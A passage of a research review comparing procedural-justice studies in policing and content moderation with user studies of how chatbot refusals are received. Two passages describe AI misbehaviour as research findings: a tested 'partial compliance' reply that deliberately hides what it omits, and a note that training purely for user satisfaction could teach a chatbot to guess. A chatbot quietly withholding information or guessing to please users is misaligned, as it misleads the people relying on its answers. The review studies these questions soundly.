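A 2013 systematic review by Mazerolle and others combined evaluations of many kinds of police programme that tried to treat people more fairly or to increase legitimacy. People were more satisfied with the police under these programmes and more willing to cooperate. The estimated effect on legitimacy was also positive, but it could have been due to chance. This is a significant gap in the evidence because much of the theory depends on legitimacy.

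### The Scottish replication

In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the Queensland result during a Scottish road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They sorted Scotland's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and randomly picked one unit in each pair to change its approach.

The researchers couldn't copy the Queensland trial exactly in Scotland. Scottish police aren't allowed to breath-test drivers at random, so officers mostly checked lights, tyres and driving, and the stops varied a lot. Officers also objected to a script because they thought it wouldn't suit real stops, so they and the researchers listed key messages that officers could work into each conversation in their own way. Officers also gave drivers a leaflet that thanked them, explained the campaign and invited their views.

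Before the trial began, the researchers noticed that many officers were already doing much of this, including explaining why they had stopped people, reassuring nervous drivers and trying to build rapport. At least 80% of drivers' answers to each question about the stop were already positive.

Drivers' ratings of fair treatment and their satisfaction with the stop rose during the campaign in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units that used the messages and leaflet. The new approach therefore seems to have made both worse than usual practice did. It had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy, although all seven of the effects the researchers estimated were negative.

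This is weak evidence of harm. Drivers returned only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%), and two of the comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. The differences in fairness and satisfaction met only a lenient statistical threshold, one that chance alone would meet one time in ten. But the trial gives good reason to doubt that adding the right phrases to a conversation will reliably improve it.

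MacQueen and Bradford suggested several explanations. The extra material may have kept drivers waiting too long. A later analysis of the Queensland data, which MacQueen and Bradford cite, found that the benefits shrank once a stop ran past a "sweet spot" in length. Officers trying to remember their messages may also have sounded bureaucratic.

The two researchers later held nine group interviews with officers from the units that had used the messages. Many had misunderstood the trial's purpose and what it required of them. Scotland had recently merged eight regional forces into one, and officers felt the new organisation was treating them unfairly. Some didn't follow the instructions, and their resentment may have affected how they treated drivers.

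The Scottish result matters very little for chatbots if the officers' resentment caused it, since a company can change a chatbot's replies without winning over a workforce. But it matters a great deal if the cause was stilted delivery, because a model trained to cover a checklist can easily produce a refusal that includes every recommended element and reads like a form letter.

### Fewer arrests, but similar opinions of the police

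More thorough training might prevent half-hearted delivery. The criminologist David Weisburd and his colleagues tested this in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their trial covered 28 officers and 120 crime hot spots, which are small areas with a lot of crime. They randomly chose some of the officers to receive intensive training in procedural justice before patrolling their hot spots.

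The trained officers made about 60% fewer arrests than the others, and crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots. Residents of the trained officers' areas were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Yet they didn't rate the police as significantly more procedurally just or legitimate than residents of the other hot spots did.

The trial is a poor test of manner alone, because the officers also made 60% fewer arrests, which changed what happened to people as well as how they were spoken to. The survey also covered residents in general, many of whom had probably never spoken to one of the 28 officers. A chatbot's user always experiences the refusal herself, so the lack of change in residents' opinions is little evidence of how she would respond. The fall in crime still matters because it shows that a programme can have large practical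 effects that a survey of perceived fairness would miss.

### Calling victims after the police close their case

Unlike these drivers and residents, many crime victims have asked the police for help and not received it. In London, investigators close most reports of vehicle crime after a first look because they have no suspect, CCTV footage or other promising lead. The victim gets a standard letter or email with a crime reference number and some advice.

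Researchers have tested whether a phone call from an officer makes it easier for victims to accept that their case will stay closed. This is the closest parallel in policing to a chatbot's refusal, because someone has asked for help, the authority has decided not to give it, and the conversation won't change that. The two important differences are that the victims usually knew the decision before the call and that what they wanted was harmless. Their position is therefore more like the woman's when she asks about eviction than when she asks about her tablets.

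*Reassurance Contacts by Local Police Officers with Victims of Vehicle Crime* (Clark, 2021) describes a trial in the London boroughs of Camden and Islington, where Clark belonged to the local police command. The trial included 762 victims of vehicle crime and 564 victims of bicycle theft. Clark randomly assigned about half of each group to receive a call from a local officer.

The officer said they had read the report and confirmed that nobody would investigate further. The officer then explained how the police would still use the information, for example to plan patrols, and offered advice on preventing another theft. Officers had a list of points to cover but no script, and they could show sympathy as they saw fit. Test calls lasted five to ten minutes, and Clark estimated that each cost £6.79 in police time.

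Other officers, who didn't know which victims were in the call group, later surveyed both groups by telephone and got 498 replies. The table shows how much more satisfied the call group was on each question, in standard deviations. A negative number means it was less satisfied.

| What the survey asked about | Bicycle theft | Vehicle crime |
|---|---|---|
| Police actions when the victim reported the crime | 0.19 (could be chance) | −0.16 |
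| Follow-up by the police | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Being kept informed | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Being updated | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Treatment by the police | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| The service overall | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Whether the service met expectations | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Opinion of the police before the crime | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Whether that opinion had since changed | 0.26 | −0.10 |

The differences for vehicle crime could all easily be due to chance. In the published version of the study, *How Should the Police Let Victims Down?*, Clark, Ariel and Harinam (2023) put the improvement for victims of bicycle theft at 5–15%.

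They think expectations explain the contrast. People who lose a bicycle don't expect the police to do much, so a call is a pleasant surprise. People who lose a car expect an investigation, and a friendly call confirming there won't be one leaves them as disappointed as before.

This is plausible, but nobody asked the victims beforehand what they expected. The table also shows that bicycle owners in the call group recalled a higher opinion of the police from before the theft, which a later call couldn't have changed. The call may have made them remember the police more kindly. But the call group was also more likely to answer the survey (44% against 36%), so its respondents may have included more people who already liked the police. If so, part of the call's apparent benefit comes from who answered.

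The trial may also understate the effect of a call. Officers reached only 56% of the vehicle crime victims and 59% of the bicycle theft victims they were supposed to ring, possibly because police calls showed up as an unknown number. Clark rightly counted everyone in their assigned group, since people who answer calls from unknown numbers may differ from people who don't, but this means the averages include many people who never had the conversation.

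### Why the second London trial found the opposite

A much larger trial then found a benefit for the kind of victim who had not benefited in the first. *Mind the Police Dissatisfaction Gap* (2022) reports on 7,565 victims of vehicle crime across most of London in autumn 2021. The police tried to phone victims with even crime reference numbers. Callers explained that the decision to close the case followed the force's standard criteria, checked the facts of the report with the victim and expressed sympathy.

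Among those who answered the survey, 62% of the call group were satisfied overall, compared with 40% of the others. The difference was 51 percentage points for people who had reported the crime online, but 12 points for people who had reported it by phone and so had already spoken to someone.

Only 502 people replied to the survey, about 7% of those invited. The call group replied slightly more often, possibly because the call prompted some grateful people to respond. Even if all those extra replies came from satisfied people, removing them would still leave a gap of about 18 points. A subtler difference in who replied could matter more, and the response rate is too low to rule that out.

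The group sizes also look slightly unusual. Even and odd numbers should divide 7,565 people almost equally, but there were 3,653 in the call group and 3,912 in the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about three times in a thousand. Eligibility may therefore have been decided differently in the two groups, although the difference would have to be large to explain 22 points.

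Calls may have helped vehicle crime victims in 2021 but not in 2020 for several reasons. The later callers explained the decision more fully, and victims were texted beforehand to expect the call. The first trial may also have included fewer people who had reported online, the group that benefits most, but it didn't record how people reported. It had only 270 replies from vehicle crime victims, though more replies might not have turned its slightly negative results positive.

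Expectations can't easily explain both results. *Mind the Police Dissatisfaction Gap* also uses them as an explanation, suggesting that people who reported online expected very little and were pleasantly surprised. But these people were victims of vehicle crime too, and the explanation for the first result was that such victims supposedly have high expectations. To settle this, researchers would have to ask victims what they expect before anyone calls them.

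In the second trial, people who had reported by phone were more often satisfied when the call lasted five minutes or less (78%) than when it lasted longer (51%). Calls probably ran longer with people who were already upset, so this doesn't show that officers should hurry. The benefit the trial found was about twice as large among Black and Asian respondents (33 points) as among white British respondents (17 points). That fits Lind and Tyler's idea that fair treatment matters most to people who are unsure of their standing, but with so few replies in each group, the difference may not be reliable.

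### Letters, second calls and emails

Buchnik, Ariel and Itskovich (2024), in *Victims' satisfaction with police communication strategies in discontinued cases*, tested a call based on procedural justice with victims in southern Israel who had reported a crime online and whose cases the police had closed. The call made no significant difference to the victims' satisfaction, sense of fair treatment, trust in the police or feeling of security.

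The researchers then compared victims by the other contact they had received. Victims who had received only a letter were no more satisfied than those who had heard nothing. Those who had spoken to an investigator by phone were more satisfied and thought the process was fairer, but a second, specially designed call did not improve either result further. None of these forms of contact improved trust or the sense of security.

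These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the researchers chose who got the extra call at random, but not who got a letter or spoke to an investigator. Investigators may be more likely to call about serious or promising cases, and victims may be pleased with the effort rather than the conversation. In the randomised comparison, the extra call didn't help, which is hard to reconcile with the 51-point difference among online reporters in London. The two results are more compatible if many of the Israeli victims had already talked to an investigator, because the first human conversation may provide most of the benefit.

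*The Impact of Online Crime Reporting on Community Trust* (Police Chief Magazine, 2023), by the researchers who ran the project in Portland, Oregon, describes a survey of more than 1,200 people who had reported crimes through the police website. Only 16% were satisfied with how the police had handled their report. When the others said what would have helped, the most common answer by far was any kind of follow-up.

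Officers in 16 neighbourhoods then contacted victims by phone, voicemail or email about three weeks after their reports. Following a script, they listened, showed concern and answered questions, then explained how hard it is to solve property crimes. Of the victims they contacted, 43% were satisfied, compared with 12% of victims in six other neighbourhoods. The contacted victims also had more confidence and trust in the police, whereas the Israeli victims did not.

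The article doesn't describe random assignment, so the neighbourhoods may have differed from the start. It also compares people the police managed to contact with everyone in the other areas, and people who are easy to reach may be easier to please. The study is useful mainly because some of the contact was in writing. If an email from a named officer can help, a human voice may not be essential, but the article gives no separate results for email.

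Police action on the crime probably still matters. Jansen, Ruiter and van Steden (2024), in *Crime reporting and victim satisfaction with the police*, used a national survey of 25,760 Dutch crime victims. The most satisfied were those whom the police had spoken to in person, kept informed and helped by taking action. A survey like this can't separate the effects of communication from those of action, but it doesn't support the idea that good communication makes up for doing nothing.

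On its guidance page *What works*, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists calls to victims of unsolved crimes among the ways police have "successfully increased satisfaction". Given the first London trial's result for vehicle crime and the result of the Israeli trial, it would be more accurate to say that such calls sometimes increase satisfaction.

### Scripts, expectations and follow-up in a chatbot

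The Queensland and Scottish trials suggest that a fairer script helps most where the existing treatment is abrupt. A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" resembles the Queensland officers with their 20-second test, and a few more sentences could well improve its reply. A chatbot that already responds warmly to what the user has said is more like the Scottish officers, and requiring four more elements in every refusal could make its replies longer and less natural for little benefit.

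This comparison rests on two trials that differed in many other ways, so it justifies further testing but not a rule. A company should compare a new refusal with the one it would replace, since doing better than a deliberately curt reply would prove very little. It should also record the length of each reply, because a distressed person may not finish a long one.

The evidence on expectations is weaker still. The researchers in Portland recommended telling victims, before they fill in the online form, that follow-up is unlikely and why. This is sensible advice, but none of these trials varied what people knew before they asked for help, so it is still a hypothesis that victims would take a closed case better if they had known follow-up was unlikely.

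Follow-up has the best support of the three. It improved satisfaction in one of the two groups in the first London trial, improved it strongly in the second trial, and apparently improved it in Portland. But in the London and Israeli trials, a person made the call. Victims may have valued an officer spending ten minutes on them, much as the people in Tyler's Chicago survey cared about how hard officials had tried. An automatic message from a chatbot the next morning costs the company almost nothing, and users know it, so they might see it as more like the letter in Israel, which didn't seem to help, than like the call.

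Unlike a letter, a chatbot message has the advantage that the user can answer it and get a reply. The police trials can't show whether that is enough, because a phone call from an officer is human, spoken and two-way at once. Researchers could find out by sending people the same follow-up from either a named employee or the chatbot, with or without the chance to reply.

Timing is another problem. In the first London trial, officers rang at least a week after the crime, and in Portland it took about three weeks. That may be soon enough for someone who has lost a bicycle, but the woman with the tablets needs help the same night.

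### Why satisfaction says little about safety

The victims in these trials rated the service they received. The researchers didn't measure whether victims came to any harm afterwards, and for most victims of bicycle theft they had no particular reason to. For a suicidal user, later harm is the most important outcome, and a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for measuring it.

Because danger is rare, overall satisfaction can rise even if a new style of refusal harms the users most at risk. In an invented example, a chatbot refuses requests from 1,000 distressed users, ten of whom are in immediate danger. A gentler style of refusal raises the number of satisfied users from 400 to 620. If it also made five of the ten less likely to ring a crisis line, and all five said they were dissatisfied, the total would still be at least 615, and the company would record a large improvement.

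When 93% of people don't answer a survey about a stolen car, the result may be biased. In a survey about a conversation people had in a crisis, the users in most danger are also the least likely to answer, because some of them may be in hospital or dead.

The reply that satisfies a user more can also be less safe. The woman might be furious about a reply that leads to someone knocking on her door, but feel differently a month later, so a more dangerous reply could score higher in a survey taken soon after the conversation.

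Satisfaction and better outcomes can go together. Both London studies cite research in which fraud victims who received supportive phone calls were more satisfied and less likely to fall victim again. That research wasn't a controlled experiment, but it did measure what happened to people after the call. In the three-city trial, however, crime fell without any significant change in how fair residents thought the police were. In Israel, victims who had spoken to an investigator were more satisfied but felt no more secure.

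To learn whether its refusals keep people safe, a company would therefore have to measure safety separately. With users' consent, it could ask the next day whether they had contacted a crisis line, told anyone how they felt or moved the tablets out of reach. These answers would at least concern the danger, though they too would be incomplete, since the people most at risk may again not reply.

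## What happens after social media platforms explain a removal

Most people in the police trials never answered the survey, but social media companies can check their own records to see whether someone breaks the rules again after losing a post. They also refuse people on a scale similar to a chatbot's, mostly through automated systems. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal explanations on the discussion site Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and found that bots had posted 86% of them.

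Content moderation is a good way to test whether explanation and respect still matter when a machine delivers the decision. The main difference from a chatbot's refusal is that a removal penalises something the person has already said. Someone who loses a post may feel accused, while a tenant who can't get a chatbot to answer a question about eviction probably just feels stuck.

### Feeling fairly treated and breaking the rules again

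Tom Tyler and others ran the only randomised test among these studies, on Facebook, and published it in 2021. They first found that users who thought Facebook had removed their post fairly were less likely to break the rules later. They then randomly chose some users whose posts had been removed to receive a message emphasising the fairness of Facebook's procedures. Those users later broke the rules less often than users who got no message.

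The message probably caused the difference, but why it worked is less clear. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) describes the message as education about the platform's rules, so it may have worked by teaching people what Facebook didn't allow. The message didn't change the removal process, so a company can apparently improve behaviour just by telling people that its process is fair. That won't reassure anyone who already worries that a hearing is a pretence if the people heard can't affect the decision.

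*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people whom Twitter had recently made to delete a tweet for breaking its rules on abuse, hateful conduct or promoting suicide and self-harm. Twitter showed the invitation to 186,405 accounts, and 10,487 people (5.6%) started the survey. According to the company's records, 22% of them broke a rule again over the next 90 days.

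People who thought Twitter's process was fair were slightly less likely to break a rule again. The paper gives the strength of the link as −0.05 in its text and −0.07 in a diagram. If −0.05 is right, someone who rated the process one standard deviation fairer than average had roughly a 20% chance of reoffending instead of 22%. Past violations predicted reoffending better (0.13), but all the factors in the model together explained only 3% of the variation. Since nobody varied how Twitter treated people, even this small link may not be causal.

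The survey is more informative about what people count as fair. Users' ratings of voice, explanation, respect and similar features were more strongly linked to overall fairness (0.52) than their agreement with the decision was (0.35). Respect had the strongest correlation of any single item (0.64), followed by understanding the reason (0.61). The researchers were surprised by the result for respect, because nobody from Twitter had spoken to these users. They suggest that the lack of direct contact may itself have felt disrespectful.

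Many users hadn't set out to break a rule. About a third said they had thought their tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. A quarter either believed that Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure. An explanation can help these people by telling them what to avoid next time, even if it doesn't make them feel any better about Twitter. The woman who asked about her tablets would not benefit in this way, because she isn't trying to follow a chatbot's rules and failing for lack of information.

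### Why Nextdoor looked different

Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler (2025) ran a similar study on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of teaching notes on the study, summarises the main results. The researchers surveyed 1,004 people who had lost a post and 2,536 who had reported someone else's, then followed their activity for three months. People who thought the moderation was fair visited slightly more often (0.047) and reported more posts. They were not significantly less likely to lose another post (−0.032).

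The researchers offer several explanations for the difference from Facebook and Twitter. Volunteers, not company staff, make most decisions on Nextdoor, which reports that nearly 200,000 of them reviewed 90% of reported content. Users may also know the people they are arguing with, and a quarrel about a local road can affect their lives more than one about a film. When Nextdoor users judged how fair a decision was, the outcome mattered about as much as the process, whereas on Twitter the process mattered more. If these explanations are right, fair process has less influence on behaviour where people have more at stake offline, which would make it less promising for use with someone in crisis.

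But the platforms may not differ. The Nextdoor estimate (p = 0.53) is compatible with a true figure between about −0.13 and 0.07, a range that easily includes the Twitter result. The study was too small to detect such a weak link reliably. Also, about a third of the people who had a post removed didn't remember it, so the fairness of the removal is unlikely to have influenced them.

### Explanations and removals on Reddit

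Katsaros and colleagues report that in a 2019 study of Reddit by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, users who had a post removed were less likely to have another removed if they had received an explanation. However, moderators decided which removals to explain, and they may have given explanations more often to users who seemed willing to learn. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users who had posts removed, in which 37% said they didn't understand why and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate.

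Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, came closer to isolating the effect of removing comments without running an experiment. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Simply comparing users before and after a removal would be misleading, because someone who writes an abusive comment may be at their angriest and about to calm down anyway.

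About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared the last comment each of these users made between the offence and the removal with the first one they made after the removal. To allow for people calming down with time, they paired each user with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer, and measured the second user's behaviour around the same point, before that user had received a penalty. If the first user improved more than the second, the removal was the likely reason.

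Users broke the rules less in their first comment after a removal, and the paired users showed no similar improvement. This was true both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs) and elsewhere on the forum (775 pairs). Swearing did not fall significantly.

This comparison is stronger evidence of cause than a survey, but weaker than random assignment. A moderator who finds one bad comment might look through the user's other recent comments and remove some of those too, which would make behaviour just before the removal look worse than behaviour just after it. The comparison also covers only people who kept commenting, and users who had a comment removed left the forum somewhat more often than others did. It can't show the effect of explanations either, because moderators usually gave a reason and instructions for appealing when they removed a comment.

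Reddit moderators often explain removals in public, so Jhaver and colleagues studied how these explanations affected onlookers in two large forums. They matched people who had commented in a discussion containing an explanation with similar people who hadn't. The onlookers posted more over the following months, but the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve. Matching can't rule out other differences between the groups, and some onlookers may never have read the explanation. The finding has little bearing on chatbots because a refusal in a private chat has no audience.

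### Does the refusal have to come from a person?

In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) reviewed recent studies to ask whether justice needs "a human face". They conclude that designers can build voice, explanation and respect into automated moderation, provided they understand what people like and dislike about algorithms. They accept that these qualities seem hard to reconcile with decisions by algorithm.

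In the analysis of 11.8 million explanations, people seemed to react best to bots. Zhou and colleagues used account names to sort moderators into bots, individuals using their own accounts, and shared team accounts. They then estimated how likely each user was to cut back sharply on posting or to keep having posts removed, which they called self-censorship and resistance. They counted users who did neither as compliant. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.045 higher after a bot's message than after an individual moderator's, and 0.078 higher than after a team account's. Self-censorship was lowest after bots and highest after team accounts.

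Zhou and colleagues think people see a bot's message as routine rule enforcement, not as a judgment on them. They suggest that a team account makes an appeal seem hopeless because it is neither clearly human nor clearly automated. Both ideas are plausible, but the three kinds of account were used for rather different tasks.

| Who posted the explanation | Number of explanations | Share about the user's account | Share about harmful or illegal content |
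|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 10,163,786 | 55% | 0.5% |
| Individual moderator | 1,074,185 | 15% | 3.8% |
| Team account | 557,065 | 18% | 7.0% |

One account problem is being too new to post. This resolves itself as the account ages, so the user will look compliant whatever the message said. Bots also did better within each type of violation, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. But moderators probably leave the clearest cases of each type to bots and handle the awkward ones themselves.

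*Who Should Set the Standards?* reports that the 2019 Reddit research found no significant difference between explanations from bots and from people. So there is little evidence that automation makes an explanation of a routine removal better or worse.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run a more direct test. Engadget's *Facebook is notifying some users whose posts were removed by automation* describes a trial in which some people saw whether technology or a human reviewer had decided to remove their post. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended telling users when automation removed their posts, after Meta's automated systems mistakenly took down an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms. Meta later introduced such notices worldwide, but it doesn't seem to have published the trial's results. The notes on the Nextdoor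 study list the release of those results among the field's needs.

A chatbot may not get the benefit of seeming impersonal. The gambler has told it what he has told no one else, so if it refuses him after weeks of sympathetic conversation, he could easily take the refusal personally. A notice from a separate safety filter is more like a message from a Reddit bot that checks the age of accounts, because nobody has a relationship with either. If Zhou and colleagues are right about team accounts, it would be worst if he couldn't tell whether the model, a filter or an employee had stopped him. A company could avoid that by naming the source.

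Zhou and colleagues also compared the wording of the explanations. Warm messages and messages that gave causes and reasons were associated with fewer repeat violations. Long, elaborate messages were associated with more, and this link was several times stronger for harmful or illegal content (0.90) than for account problems (0.19). The researchers suggest that a long justification makes the penalty seem more serious and provokes people to resist. But moderators may also write longer messages to the users who cause the most trouble, which could explain the link even if length provoked no one. The researchers advise particular care in applying their findings to more vulnerable people. Studies of explanations in chatbot refusals are a better guide to what a chatbot should write.

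### The right to a reason and an appeal

Platforms often fail to give a usable reason. In New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare*, a writer describes losing a TikTok account after doing little more than watching videos. TikTok cited its youth safety policy and refused to say more, which left the writer feeling "guilty of some secret crime".

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent account ban, which it decided in June 2026. Many commenters said Meta had banned them without giving a reason they could understand, or that they couldn't appeal. Some believed no human had looked at their case, even on appeal, and some described damage to their mental health. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the number of comments doesn't measure how often bans go wrong.

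The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the account holder had threatened a journalist, but it also set out principles for other bans. The Board said platforms should give detailed reasons, disclose any use of automation, let people appeal in writing and prioritize human review in borderline cases. Written appeals matter because a reviewer may have missed the context. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* gives the examples of satire and posts that condemn what they show.

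The European Union has made much of this a legal duty through its Digital Services Act. Under Article 17, a company that stores content for its users must send a statement of reasons when it restricts that content, or suspends an account, because the content was illegal or against its terms. The statement has to cover:

- what the company has restricted, and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision
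- the law or the term of service it applied, and why the content broke it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to let users contest a decision free of charge for at least six months. Platforms must reverse mistakes without undue delay, and they can't decide complaints by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company.

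Research on Wikipedia suggests that a successful appeal may also affect later behaviour. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that blocked editors who won an appeal were less likely to offend again. Winning typically shortened the block by only 22 hours, and the length of a block made no noticeable difference to later behaviour. The paper argues that the result isn't just due to innocent editors winning their appeals, because editors who apologised, and so were presumably guilty, also reoffended less. It doesn't claim to have shown that winning an appeal caused the difference.

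These duties don't fit a chatbot's refusal, because OpenAI isn't taking down anything the woman has published when ChatGPT declines to name a lethal dose. Banning her account would be closer to what Article 17 covers. If the law treats OpenAI as storing her chats on her behalf, the company would arguably owe her a statement of reasons for a ban based on what she wrote. Article 20 is a worse fit, because it applies to services that spread users' content to the public, and her chats are private.

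The Act now applies to ChatGPT in another way, because the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks and independent audits among the new duties. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only some of the chatbot's users.

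The Act requires these risk assessments to consider serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, so the designation could push OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT treats distressed users, at least when they use it to search. The designation doesn't give individual users a right to know why ChatGPT refused them or to have someone review the decision.

### Why fewer violations is the wrong goal in a crisis

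By its own standards, a social media platform succeeds when someone stops posting what it forbids. A chatbot company that counted forbidden requests would similarly record a success if the woman never mentioned her tablets again, whether she had felt better, swallowed them or asked a different chatbot.

The Twitter study's main measure of success was that people broke no further rules. Its sample included people who had broken the rule on promoting suicide and self-harm, some of whom may have been in distress themselves. If they stopped tweeting about it, the study could have counted that as a success, even though their friends had one less chance to notice.

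Forbidding a subject can also push people towards more harmful material. Srinivasan and colleagues describe research by Chancellor and others on Instagram's ban of 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Variants of the tags appeared, and the posts under them contained more self-loathing and more material likely to trigger self-harm. The research followed a community, not individuals, so it can't show that the ban made anyone more ill. It does show how people could keep promoting eating disorders after a company removes the forbidden words.

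Self-censorship, which Zhou and colleagues measured on Reddit, is closer to what should worry a chatbot company. It was most likely after removals for harmful or illegal content, with an average probability of 0.145, compared with 0.081 after removals for bad formatting. Messages that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with slightly less withdrawal but more repeat violations. A forum moderator might reasonably decide against such messages for that reason. If the pattern held for chatbots, they could still be the better choice with the woman, because the chatbot can refuse the same question again as long as she keeps talking to it.

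The Nextdoor study's count of later visits comes closest to measuring whether people keep seeking help, but a return visit to a chatbot can be a good or bad sign. It may be good if the woman comes back the next morning, but the man who finds messages in his electricity bills may be coming back because he is getting worse. A company would have to know why each of them returned and whether they had talked to anyone else in the meantime.

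## How people take a chatbot's refusal

Researchers have also studied how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. Most participants were paid volunteers asking harmless questions, but one study covered people who use chatbots for mental health support. The volunteers' ratings are more precise but less relevant to a distressed user than the accounts of people seeking support. The two seem to conflict on whether a chatbot should make it obvious that it is refusing.

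### A bare "no" and the alternatives

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of chatbot refusal: brief, factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests that a chatbot is technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests that its rules forbid. People found the brief style, which gives no reason, more frustrating, less useful, less appropriate and less relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

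*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of replies on 480 people, who rated 3,840 replies in total. Each person asked a chatbot eight ready-made questions and imagined a purpose for each one. For a request for classic jokes, the purpose could be harmless, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or harmful, such as reworking the jokes into insults.

Four of the eight questions got a full answer. The other four got a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to something related, and what the researchers call partial compliance, in which the chatbot sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't mention that anything is missing. The table gives the average ratings implied by the researchers' estimates, on a scale from 1 to 7.

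| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Feeling disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Giving a reason raised perceived transparency by about 1.5 points compared with a flat refusal, but raised satisfaction by only about 0.8. Redirection did no better than giving a reason, which is a little surprising because people responded so well to the diverting style in the earlier research.

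People preferred a full answer even when they were imagining a harmful purpose, so a company can't use their ratings to decide which requests to refuse. Satisfaction was about 0.8 points lower with the vague answer than with a full one when the imagined purpose was harmless, and about 2 points lower when it was harmful. Someone with a harmful purpose may need exactly the details that the vague answer leaves out, and so be more likely to notice that they are missing. The woman with the tablets would probably notice too, because she wants a number.

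The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched people's expectations of what the chatbot should share. But Zheng and colleagues asked about both in the same short questionnaire, and someone annoyed by a reply will probably rate it low on both. Explanations of how crime victims reacted to a closed case also involved expectations.

None of the study's questions came from a person in crisis, and many were so harmless that there was no convincing reason to refuse them, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. The study may therefore understate how much a good reason helps. It also stopped after one reply to each question, so people had no chance to argue or ask again.

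### When the refusals keep coming

A chatbot may refuse the gambler who wants a forged bank letter ten times in an evening. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a reason for a refusal still helps when refusals are frequent. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions with an AI system's responses. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of its other answers were true and half were false.

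Some groups saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table shows people's average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Number of refusals | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 (difference could be chance) |

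Nahar and colleagues conclude that explaining refusals is unlikely to make up for refusing too often. But people may also have been tired of the wording, since there were only two reasons and anyone who met four refusals read each reason twice. The experiment can't separate the effect of more refusals from the effect of reading the same sentence again. This matters for the gambler because the chatbot has to keep refusing the forgery, but it could avoid repeating itself by saying more about the reason or responding to whatever he has just added.

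The refusals didn't noticeably change people's overall opinion of the system, whether or not the system explained them. But people who particularly dislike uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Someone in crisis may also be desperate for a definite answer, but the questionnaire measured a lasting personality trait, so this result may not apply to a passing state of mind.

People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Training a chatbot purely to satisfy users could therefore teach it to guess.

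These results are hard to apply to distressed users, mainly because the system refused for lack of knowledge. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" implies nothing about the person who asked, whereas a refusal on safety grounds often implies something about them, and the reason given may be what hurts them.

### How models now phrase a refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the study that classified refusals by their language, gives an idea of how often models' responses include a judgment about the request. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another AI model to label the responses. Its labels mostly agreed with those that human coders had given to 100 examples.

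Most of the refusals (70%) gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do what the user asked. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. Substantial alternative help was included in 39% of refusals.

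Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the most empathetic and least critical, but about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong. The researchers worry that this could deepen the shame of people who already blame themselves, and note that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

The 40% figure probably comes from only a few requests, because the core of the test set contained just ten for each type of harm. The label is also broad enough to cover replies that call the requested act harmful. If a chatbot gives the woman its true reason for not naming a dose, that she might die, its reply could conceivably get the same label as one that calls her question inappropriate. She would probably feel very differently about the two, but the study covered only the wording of replies, not how people felt when reading them.

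### What people seeking support say about refusals

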